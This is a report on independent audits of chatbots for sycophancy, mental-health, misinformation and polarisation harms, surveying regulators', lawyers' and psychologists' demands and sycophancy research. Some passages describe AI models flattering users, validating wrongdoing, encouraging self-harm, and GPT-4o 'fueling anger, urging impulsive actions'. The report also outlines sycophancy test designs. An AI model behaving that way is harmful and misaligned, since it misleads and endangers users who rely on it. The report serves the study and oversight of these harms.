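# Independent Audit and Certification of AI Products for Sycophancy, Mental-Health, Misinformation and Polarisation Harms

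## What is an independent audit of an AI product, and what harms would it look for?

An independent audit of an AI product is an examination of the product against stated criteria by a party that neither built it nor answers to its maker. Outside accountants have long checked companies' financial statements, and outside laboratories have long tested consumer goods. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than either, although far more people now depend on them than a few years ago. Most of the AI products in question are chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that converse in ordinary language. Scientists and campaigners have called for audits of them, as have US state attorneys general in a letter to AI companies. They are concerned about sycophancy, damage to mental health, misinformation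 and political polarisation.

Very many people use chatbots. OpenAI said its chatbot, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion active users in late 2026, up 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and 44% used ChatGPT.

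Estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for emotional support depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10% of US adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, based on the same survey, shows that the rate for emotional support or advice among adults under 30 is twice the national rate. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) uses a broader question and finds that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found that 33% had used AI for emotional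 purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Occasional use therefore probably explains part of the gap between the 10% and 33% figures.

Rare harms matter at this scale. If a chatbot with 1.2 billion users seriously hurt one in ten thousand of them, that would be 120,000 people.

### The model and the product

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns incoming text into a reply. The product that people use combines the model with instructions, memory, an interface, notifications and safeguards. The instructions are text that the company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user.

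A company can change how a chatbot affects people without changing the underlying model, and a test of the model alone would give the same result before and after. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should leave his job to open a café. With plain instructions, the chatbot asks about his savings and mentions how often new cafés close. After the company adds an instruction to be warm and encouraging, the reply opens by praising his courage and asks about savings last or not at all. The company then adds a memory feature. A week later, it supplies the model with his remarks that his boss is a bully and the café is his dream, and the new advice treats both as settled facts. Finally, the company adds notifications. At nine in the evening, he gets a message asking how the café plan is going, and he opens the app although he had meant to talk to his wife.

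JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, lists design features of this kind and the emotional risks that researchers associate with them. Some prolong the conversation, for instance by ending each reply with a question or a teaser. Others make it awkward to leave, such as answering a goodbye with "I'll miss you". The list also includes daily login streaks and long-term memory. The commission notes that most of these features can also help people (a follow-up question may lead a student to learn more), and that there is little evidence so far that any one of them causes harm across a whole population.

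JCOTS also sees little point in a separate policy category for "AI companions", the chatbots that companies market as friends or partners. People who want emotional support mostly use general-purpose chatbots, and in the British data JCOTS cites, only 5% of these people used a product sold for companionship. An audit limited to products sold as companions would miss most of the use that worries people.

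### Who does the examining

If the maker of the café chatbot is about to release its memory feature and wants to know whether it is safe, its own staff can test it. They have better access than any outsider to the code, records of past conversations and results of earlier experiments, but they work for a company that wants to release on time. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their work or sign off early.

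The company can also hire a contractor, who brings a fresh perspective and perhaps a specialism the company lacks, such as clinical psychology, but not necessarily independence. Brundage and colleagues write that when outside testers rely on non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A contractor may also do an excellent job on a question that the company chose because it expected a favourable answer.

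Academic researchers choose their own questions and normally publish what they find. But most have to work with the public version of the product, and they usually want to learn about chatbots in general rather than pass or fail a particular one.

An independent audit is meant to combine an outsider's freedom with something closer to an insider's access. It is a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, meant to give other people grounds for confidence. Brundage and colleagues distinguish two activities that an audit may involve. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as the company's claim that it tried the memory feature on conversations with people in distress. Evaluation means measuring or analysing how a system or an organisation performs. Independence depends partly on money, since companies often pay the firms that audit them. Brundage and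 colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, making staff wait before moving between auditor and company, and stopping companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

Certification goes further than an audit: an authorised body formally states that a product or company meets an agreed standard, and can withdraw that statement. Audit findings may be mixed, but a certifying body has to decide whether the standard has been met. The power to withdraw a certificate matters more for chatbots than for products that stay the same after they are sold. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it. A certificate issued before the memory feature was added, for example, could not be relied on afterwards.

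### Procedures, behaviour and effects

Auditors can examine how a company works, how its product behaves, or what happens to the people who use it. Each requires different evidence, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another.

An audit of procedures looks at records, meetings and responsibilities. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions by three former US consumer-protection officials, gives a fair idea of what auditors would ask: who approved the last model update, how the company tracks complaints about flattery, and whether any executive's pay depends on user growth or on the number of messages people send each day. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to take this organisation-wide view because even a rigorous test of one component can give a false picture of the whole. The weakness of this kind of audit is that a company may follow sensible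 procedures and still release something harmful.

An auditor tests a product's behaviour by sending it messages and grading the replies. The messages often come from a simulated user, a scripted or AI-played person who keeps up a conversation over many turns. These tests are fairly cheap to run and can be repeated after each update, but they don't directly show whether the replies harm the people who read them.

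Evidence about a product's effects has to come from studying the people who use it. AISI calls this kind of research, which includes randomised trials, a "human impact study". In one experiment, it compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot to people who searched the internet themselves. Both methods increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation by almost exactly the same amount. AISI adds that other studies have found AI doing more to spread false beliefs than its own study found, so this result is not conclusive. An auditor could not have detected the improvement from the chatbot's answers alone, since some may have been wrong even though users ended up better informed. Conversely, every reply in a six-month correspondence might pass inspection while the user gradually stops seeing friends.

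### The four harms

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It does not include politeness or agreement with a user who is correct. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which models validated both sides of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the user presented. The same chatbot could, for example, tell each of two quarrelling sisters that she was right. In the best-known case of sycophancy, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was excessively flattering.

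Mental-health harm covers emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people, delusion, self-harm and suicide. One form, the delusional spiral, is a long exchange in which a chatbot and a user reinforce the user's false belief. In one case JCOTS recounts, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers artificial characters to talk to. JCOTS also describes a 2026 study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long use. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. The researchers chose these people because they had reported severe harm, so the figures do not give a rate for ordinary users.

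Misinformation means false or misleading factual claims, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. In an AISI study of persuasion, models prompted to fill a political conversation with facts became more persuasive but less accurate. A listener would have had trouble noticing the errors, because the replies looked better informed. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), published by Pew, reports that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure leaves out errors people didn't notice, and may include accurate claims they mistook for errors.

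Polarisation here means affective polarisation, which is dislike of political opponents as people rather than disagreement about policy. Suppose a woman complains to a chatbot about voters for the other party, and it replies that they are selfish and beyond persuading. Her views on tax and immigration stay the same, but she may think less of a neighbour who votes for that party. The nearest experimental evidence comes from AISI, which found that conversations with chatbots shift people's attitudes on political issues, and that larger models shift them further. But a change of mind about an issue can leave a person's feelings about opponents unchanged, or even soften them.

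One conversation can involve all four harms. A man might tell a chatbot he suspects that officials rigged his town's election. If the chatbot agrees without evidence, its sycophantic reply is also misinformation. Over several evenings, it may also describe everyone who accepts the result as complicit, and he may come to despise half the town. If he is already unwell and sleeping badly, he may start to believe that he alone has uncovered the plot and that the vote counters are watching him. An auditor who records that transcript under only one harm will undercount the other three.

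Sycophancy and misinformation overlap only partly. Chatbots also make false statements that no user wanted to hear, because they write replies by predicting likely words, and a likely sentence can be false. Stopping a chatbot from flattering users would not remove those errors.

### Approval, training and A/B tests

Much sycophancy probably comes from training models on human approval. After a model has learned to predict text, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use these choices to build a second model, the reward model, which estimates how much people would like an answer, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Sharma and colleagues (2024) analysed comparisons of this kind from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers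 that matched the user's beliefs. The reward model learns that preference along with the sensible ones. Suppose that, when two answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, raters choose the one that agrees 55 times out of 100. Agreement then raises an answer's score slightly on many questions, and training that pushes hard for higher scores can turn the raters' slight preference into a strong habit in the chatbot.

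The strength of the evidence for this account is somewhat debatable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational. It formalises the mechanism and proposes a change to training that keeps agreement from rising while staying as close as possible to the result of ordinary training. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because agreement and quality are entangled in the judgments themselves. Both could be right, since a different training rule might work even if more data of the same kind would not. On either view, flattery can appear without anyone at the company intending it, so an auditor cannot rule it out by reading the company's stated aims.

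User approval can enter again after release through A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns real users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. Half the users might get the café chatbot with the line about warmth and half without it, and the company would compare the groups after a fortnight. Because chance decides who gets which version, a difference between large groups is good evidence that the line caused it. What the company learns about harm depends on what it measures. If it counts only return visits, a man who comes back every night because he has stopped sleeping improves the result. One question on Georgetown Law's list is whether companies have tested how sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour compare in their effects on growth, time spent and paid subscriptions.

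## Who is asking for outside scrutiny of product design, and for what?

The demands with the most legal weight come from 42 US Attorneys General (2025), the chief legal officers of states and territories, who wrote to 13 AI companies on 9 December. The recipients included the makers of the big general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and companies that sell AI companions, such as Character Technologies, Chai AI and Nomi AI. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, called the letter the "bipartisan consensus of nearly every attorney general", as reported by Inside Investigator. This slightly exaggerates the support, since 42 is three quarters of the 56 attorneys general.

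### The attorneys general's letter

Unlike campaigners, attorneys general can sue. The signatories say they are concerned that companies are already breaking state laws on defective products, risk warnings, deceptive practices and children's privacy. They therefore present audits and the other safeguards partly as a way for companies to meet existing legal duties.

Their evidence is mostly press reports and lawsuits. They cite several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, along with cases of poisoning, domestic violence and hospitalisation for psychosis. These cases are good reason to investigate further, but they can't show how common such harm is, and in many of them it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot.

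The letter's definitions would also be hard for an auditor to use. The attorneys general are worried about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", and they define a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one in which the chatbot presents itself as human. A wrong date for a battle would qualify. Every chatbot on the market would fail a test that applied this wording literally, so an auditor would need a narrower definition.

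In item 8 of their 16 demands, the attorneys general call on companies to submit their models to independent audits that state and federal regulators could review. They do not specify who would choose or pay the auditor, what standard a model would have to meet, or what would happen if it failed. They also write "models", which, read literally, leaves out product features such as memory and notifications.

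Companies would also conduct regular, formal assessments of child safety and share them with auditors and regulators. Each company would presumably write its own assessments, so the independent check would come from those reviewers. Parents might not see the assessments, because this part of the demand does not require companies to publish them.

The most ambitious part of item 8 would let academics and civil-society groups evaluate systems before release without fear of retaliation, and publish their findings without the company's approval. A 2024 open letter had already asked companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban good-faith researchers. Testing before release would add a chance to find faults before they reach anyone. Outsiders had no such chance with the flattering GPT-4o update, which they first saw when everyone else did. The right to publish would limit companies'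 influence over outside testing, which Brundage and colleagues warn about.

But a company that releases an update every few weeks cannot host every academic who applies, and the letter does not specify who would choose among them. If the company chooses, it can favour people who have been kind to it before, which makes their freedom to publish a weaker safeguard.

Several other demands would make an audit more useful. Companies would release safety-test results before each rollout, log incidents publicly, name the executives responsible for safety, and separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue. They would also recall any product whose dangerous outputs they could not stem. Recall probably matters most, because an audit has little effect if a product that fails it stays on sale.

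The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to these changes by 16 January 2026 and, as the Connecticut Attorney General announced, to schedule meetings. They asked for replies by email and did not ask the companies to publish them, so the lack of a public promise would not show that a company had refused. It is unclear which companies replied or whether any accepted item 8.

### Experiments on memory and session length

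Much of the letter closely resembles a list that Georgetown Law published five weeks earlier, on 3 November 2025. Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, the three former consumer-protection officials whose questions about company procedures appeared above, wrote the list. Both groups ask for recalls, named executives and a public timeline for handling incidents, often in the same words. The former officials would ideally have government agencies conduct audits, and treat agency review as the minimum, while the attorneys general ask only for review. Only the attorneys general demand that outsiders be free to test before release and publish without permission.

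The former officials were responding to a blog post in which OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of conditions such as psychosis or self-harm, and how often its model's replies complied with "desired behavior". They complained that OpenAI did not explain why it chose these conditions and not others, such as substance abuse, and did not describe its method in detail. OpenAI also warned that later figures might not be comparable, in which case nobody outside the company could use them to tell whether harm was falling.

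Georgetown Law therefore wants companies to publish internal research, including controlled experiments that compare short and long memory. The attorneys general did not ask for this. Suppose the maker of the café chatbot randomly gives half its new users a version that remembers one week of conversation, and the other half a version that remembers six months. Graders then score replies from both versions for unwarranted agreement, without knowing which version wrote each reply. If the six-month version agrees more, the longer memory is the likely cause. An outsider could imitate this experiment with simulated users, but only the company can assign real users to different versions.

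The request about session length is harder to satisfy. A company could quickly check its logs to see whether replies become more flattering after the hundredth message, but people who send a hundred messages in an evening differ from people who send five. They may be lonelier, or more convinced of a theory, and the chatbot may be reacting to that rather than to the length of the conversation. The company could separate the two explanations by randomly restarting some conversations after fifty messages and comparing the replies that follow with those in conversations that weren't restarted.

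Under the list, companies would also analyse whether they had designed memory features to raise engagement and subscription revenue or to improve safety and accuracy, and would audit whether their training data rewards agreement or flattery. Nguyen, Meyer and Levine doubt that companies will do any of this voluntarily, because it may conflict with how they make money, and they offer the list to policymakers and enforcers as well. A duty to publish could also discourage research, because a company may decide not to run an experiment if it would have to publish a bad result. The request to run the memory experiment is therefore at least as important as the request to disclose its results.

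### Acting before the evidence is complete

In a 2025 article in *Science*, which the University of Cambridge summarises, Amy Orben of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue that good evidence arrives late because of a cycle. Technology companies spend too little on safety research, so the work falls to scientists at universities and charities, who have a fraction of the money, lack the data, and so cannot produce high-quality causal evidence in time. Without that evidence, governments struggle to regulate, and companies that escape regulation have even less reason to pay for safety research.

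Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to commit substantial money to safety research without certain kinds of causal evidence, which they also declined to fund. A product may also change every week and adapt to each user, so a study can be out of date before the researchers finish it.

This account fits chatbots fairly well, but underfunding may be only part of the problem. The Center for Humane Technology, a US campaign group that previously worked on social media, believes AI companies are almost certainly already tracking worrying incidents and user welfare without publishing their data or detailed methods. If so, more money for universities would help less than the cycle suggests, and access to what companies already know would help more.

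One of three changes Orben and Matias propose is a system of "minimum viable evidence". Orben argues that designers and scientists now often need causal evidence of harm before anyone lets them test an intervention, such as a reminder to take a break or a limit on memory. She and Matias would let those tests start earlier, alongside the research into harm. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts sitting as a "science court" would decide how much evidence was enough. They would require less evidence if a company obstructed or failed to support independent research and was also secretive about its own safety tests.

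They also want registries where the public can report harm, as people already report polluted rivers and car crashes. Existing records, such as those of deaths or domestic violence, could note whether a digital product was involved. Some small registries already exist for chatbots. For example, SPIRALS, a research group at Stanford, invites people to describe harmful experiences with chatbots and, if they wish, share the transcripts.

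The third idea comes from Green Chemistry, in which an independent body keeps lists of chemical products ranked by their potential for harm, giving manufacturers a reason to develop safer ones. A similar ranking of chatbots might mislead buyers within months, because chatbots, unlike chemicals, keep changing after they are ranked. Ranking design features could work better, since a reply that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye is much the same in every product that uses it.

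### Would a lower threshold cause false alarms?

A looser threshold would cause more false alarms, and how much that matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose scientists suspect 100 design features, of which 20 are harmful. A strict threshold might flag 10 of the harmful features and 4 of the harmless ones. A looser threshold might flag 16 of the harmful features and 16 of the harmless ones. There would then be four times as many false alarms, and they would make up half of all alarms.

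If an alarm leads only to a trial of a safer version, the lower threshold results in 12 unnecessary trials and brings 6 more harmful features under study. That seems worthwhile, since most of the trials of harmless features should clear them. If an alarm leads to a ban, users lose 12 more harmless features, including some useful ones, like the follow-up question that leads a student to learn more. The University of Cambridge's summary makes clear that the lower threshold applies to starting tests, so the proposal falls under the first, safer case. That limit may be difficult to maintain. A newspaper could easily report that a science court had found "evidence of harm" in chatbot memory, and a legislator might then treat permission to run a trial as a verdict that the feature is harmful.

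Linking the threshold to obstruction needs its own justification. A company that refuses to share data may be hiding bad results, but it may also fear a leak or have received a badly designed request, so refusal is weak evidence that its product hurts people. The better argument for the rule is that companies can gain by withholding data while missing evidence delays action, and the rule would reduce that gain. A neutral party would still have to decide what counts as obstruction. Otherwise, even a slow reply to a researcher's email could lower the threshold.

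A more practical difficulty is that the company still controls its product, so scientists with permission to test a shorter memory cannot install it in ChatGPT. They could build an imitation or study people who agree to switch memory off, but both are poor substitutes for a randomised trial in the real product. A lower threshold is therefore most useful where a regulator can order the trial.

Registries of chatbot harm would also collect false alarms. Suppose that two in every ten thousand adults have a first psychotic episode each year, whatever they do online. Among 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, that would be 240,000 people, and many of their families could sincerely report that the illness followed heavy chatbot use. Reports of car crashes are easier to interpret because investigators can compare them with the number of miles driven. A registry of chatbot harm would be much more useful for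 noticing new kinds of harm than for counting cases.

It would also miss harm that people fail to recognise. Zak Stein, a psychologist whose views the Center for Humane Technology has published, argues that extreme cases of delusion distract from a more widespread problem. In his account, people come to prefer intimacy with machines and lose some of their capacity for human relationships without becoming ill enough for a diagnosis. Few of them would think to file a report. Testing Stein's claim would require a long-term study of ordinary users, which psychologists have been asking Congress to make possible.

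### What psychologists want

Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina and a senior officer of the American Psychological Association, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In written answers afterwards (*Questions for the Record for Mitch Prinstein*, Prinstein, 2025), he gave the highest priority to studies that follow children and adolescents for many years. He also suggested experiments, including one in which adolescents would work through a disagreement with either a person or an agreeable chatbot, and researchers would then measure how well they solved problems and controlled their emotions.

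He asks for researchers to have three kinds of access. The first is to large sets of anonymised conversations, which would show how chatbots respond when young people disclose distress. The second is to training data, or at least detailed information about it, and to the algorithms behind replies and engagement features. The third is the ability to link a person's chatbot use to their survey answers or health records. This is the most valuable for studying harm, because transcripts don't show what happens to users after they close the app.

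In testimony to senators, Prinstein (2025) asked Congress to require independent testing before release for any AI system that children can use, and to make developers limit what he calls incessant agreement, since parents cannot switch it off. His case for limiting agreement goes further than his evidence. He describes chatbots as "exquisitely engineered" to exploit adolescents' brains, although companies may not have intended the flattery. He reports that adolescents who use AI for companionship tend to be lonelier, but lonely adolescents may simply be more likely to seek out a chatbot. He acknowledged in the testimony that several of the papers it cites were preprints or preliminary data, and that only long-term studies could move beyond predictions based on theory.

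Prinstein has since helped to organise the researchers who might run such studies. Stein founded the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, and Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced its launch in February. Its supporters include Prinstein and his university, Fairplay and the Center for Humane Technology. The coalition collects adults' accounts of changes in mood, behaviour or relationships after long use of chatbots. Later renamed the AI Psychological Research Coalition, it held its first conference in Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October and announced the outcome in *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). Psychologists, lawyers and parents attended, according to Chatterjee's *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR.

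SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) gives a fuller account, based partly on the coalition's releases. The organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. Participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research: mental illness, thinking and learning, relationships, emotion and identity, dependence, information, and child development. Misinformation fits under information, but polarisation is not named there or in the attorneys general's 16 demands. The participants also planned shared research infrastructure and a literature review that they would keep updating. Policy, legal and public-health organisations promised to work with psychologists on frameworks for safety testing, but these plans do not oblige any company to open its records.

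The coalition is independent of AI companies but not neutral. It describes its own literature review as an effort to "bridge research and advocacy", and Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the conference, said there that "we are in a public health emergency". An auditor from these groups would have no reason to please OpenAI, but might find it awkward to report that a product was harmless. Rules on auditors' independence usually concern money from the company being audited, but for these harms they might also have to cover auditors' public positions.

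Bodies with less of a campaigning history have made similar requests. According to SmarterArticles, the World Health Organization published in March 2026 the conclusions of a workshop of more than 30 specialists. The specialists recommended including mental health in impact assessments of AI systems and tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. Their recommendations covered general-purpose chatbots as well as products sold for therapy. In July, *The Lancet Psychiatry* published a paper by Jake Linardon and 19 co-authors that called for comparative trials and standardised safety tests of AI in mental health care.

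Some clinicians want to keep untested products off the market. Thoma's *Open Letter to Protect Kids from AI Companions* demands independent safety testing before launch and legal liability for psychological injury. Testimony to the Oregon Legislature describes a letter from professionals who share this concern and hold that voluntary self-regulation by companies is not enough to address the risks to children.

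### Reasons for keeping outsiders out

A company that limits access can cite its users' privacy, its trade secrets and the risk of misuse. Privacy is the most serious of these. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and deleting their names may not protect them. For example, a woman who mentions a rare illness, her employer and her daughter's school could probably be identified without her name.

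Prinstein replies that most research should rely on anonymised conversations, and that anyone linking a user's conversations to health records or surveys should first get full consent. This is sensible, but it would weaken the evidence. Someone who believes that officials are watching him is unlikely to sign a consent form, so the linked data would include too few people like him. Prinstein also considers adolescents largely incapable of informed consent to the way companies collect data now. Asking their parents may not solve this, because he told NPR, according to SmarterArticles, that children were using chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers".

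In a question to Prinstein, Senator Cory Booker said that the terms of service of several AI products call users' chat logs "proprietary data" that cannot be divulged in litigation. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold these logs, which users partly wrote, than to protect training methods and unreleased features, which competitors could copy. The attorneys general's proposal would partly protect such secrets, because regulators can review an audit without disclosing all of it to competitors. Outsiders who publish without approval are more likely to expose them, although they could report that longer memory makes a chatbot more sycophantic without revealing how the memory works.

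A published test can teach people how to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, and someone might pose as a researcher to get access. Companies could reduce both risks by checking applicants and asking for a short delay before publication. The attorneys general do not mention a delay, but a fixed one would be compatible with their demand as long as the company could not extend it to block publication. These risks are smaller for sycophancy than for weapons or hacking, because a researcher can test for flattery with something as harmless as a plan to open a café.

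The Center for Humane Technology says companies have little incentive to share what they know. It points out that companion services such as Character.AI do not even offer researchers an API, which would let their programs send messages to a model automatically. The group is asking researchers which data they need so that it can design independent infrastructure for sharing it.

Few of these proposals come close to certification. Neither the attorneys general nor Georgetown Law asks for a certificate that a product would have to hold and could lose. The ranked lists that Orben and Matias suggest are the nearest equivalent.

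| Who is asking | Type of demand | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys General | Access, audit, publication rights | Audits open to regulators; child-safety assessments; outside testing before release; publication without company approval |
| Georgetown Law | Audit, disclosure by companies | Audits by government agencies, or at least open to them; published experiments on memory and findings on session length |
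| Orben and Matias (University of Cambridge) | Access, ranking | Earlier tests of interventions, especially where companies obstruct research; harm registries; ranked lists |
| Prinstein | Access, testing | Anonymised conversations; training data and algorithms; links to health outcomes; independent tests before release |
| AI Psychological Research Coalition | Shared research, testing | Common research infrastructure; frameworks for safety testing |
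| Center for Humane Technology | Access, evaluation | Shared anonymised data; independent, comparable tests of psychological and social effects |
| Thoma | Testing, liability | Independent safety tests before launch; company liability for psychological injury |

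## Can sycophancy be measured well enough to fail a product?

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in several ways before release, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. The company describes how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The case is useful to auditors because OpenAI missed the problem despite having far better access to the product than any outsider would. It missed the problem largely because none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

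### Why OpenAI released the update

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI combines several such signals, so adding one can weaken the influence of the others. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs feedback probably favoured agreeable replies. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

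Before release, the update did well on offline evaluations, which grade a model's answers to prepared prompts. It also did well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users. The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the sycophancy because they relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had helped cause it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

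The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear to OpenAI that the model was not only flattering people but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Late that night, staff changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

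OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality or behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. The version of GPT-4o it restored was less flattering, but the model was still OpenAI's highest scorer for sycophancy when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*).

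### Three kinds of test

The simplest tests check whether a chatbot gives up a correct answer under pushback. A tester asks for the capital of France, the chatbot answers Paris, and the tester replies, "I'm fairly sure it's Nice." A sycophantic chatbot apologises and agrees. These tests are easy to score because the right answer is known. A good version also includes pushback on wrong answers, since otherwise a chatbot that never changed its answer would get full marks.

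Such tests miss flattery that involves no factual claim. In an example from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", which both contradicts and flatters the user.

Other tests therefore describe conduct that most people would condemn and check whether the chatbot approves. In one item, which The Decoder describes, a user asks whether it was okay to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. In another, from Cheng and colleagues, the user is thinking of copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. The right answer in these tests depends on moral judgment, so the auditor has to decide whose judgment to use.

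The most elaborate tests use a simulated user to see whether agreement escalates over a long conversation. The user might begin by mentioning a pattern in some lottery results. By the tenth message he thinks it could be a new law of mathematics, and by the fortieth he plans to leave his job to publish it. Each of the product's replies may go only slightly further than the last, so testing single replies could miss the problem.

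OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes conversations of this type for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The simulated user reacts to what the chatbot writes, and OpenAI grades every reply instead of only the last. These tests are more realistic than a fixed script, but two products won't face exactly the same conversation, so an auditor needs many runs to compare them fairly.

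### The Stanford study

Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested how often responses from 11 models expressed approval of users' conduct, and then studied how such approval affects people. Four of the models were proprietary, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The researchers used 11,587 prompts: 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They picked only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. An AI judge labelled the models' replies, and the researchers calculated how often a model approved of the user's action among replies that explicitly took a side.

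On the requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of 48 percentage points. The gap ranged from 38 to 55 points, according to The Decoder. On the Reddit posts, the models approved in 51% of cases, while the human rate was zero. The models also approved of 47% of the harmful actions, but the study gives no human rate for these.

The best-known result is that AI validates users more often than people do, by 49 percentage points. This figure averages the advice and Reddit results (Stanford University, 2026). Describing it as "49% more often" understates the gap, because on the requests for advice the models approved more than twice as often as people did.

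However, the approval rate leaves out the many replies that took no side. For the median model, the rate on requests for advice covered only 885 replies. A chatbot that usually answers "it depends" could score badly because of the few replies in which it takes a side, so an auditor should also report how often each product does so.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict based on a Reddit post whose author the forum had judged to be wrong. They read a reply that either approved of their conduct or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either validated or challenged them. The validating chatbot approved about as often as leading commercial products do. The table shows how people who received validation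 differed from the others on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, in a warm or neutral style | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
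| Real conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Among those whose chatbot had challenged them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received validation. This may be because the validating replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

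People still preferred the flattering version. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted it more, and said they were about 13% more likely to come back to it. Many called it "objective" or "fair". If a company chose between the two versions on ratings and return visits, it would release the flattering one, even though that version made people less willing to apologise, much as happened with GPT-4o.

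These experiments are good evidence that validation changes what people intend to do just after a conversation, but weaker evidence about real life. The effect on willingness to repair was much smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, and the researchers did not check whether people later apologised. They also had no independent judgement of who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who received validation may have deserved it.

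The experiments also compared approval with disapproval without a neutral group, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler. Cheng and colleagues report that a neutral group would have been hard to create because people often read neutral replies as approval.

### What companies report about current models

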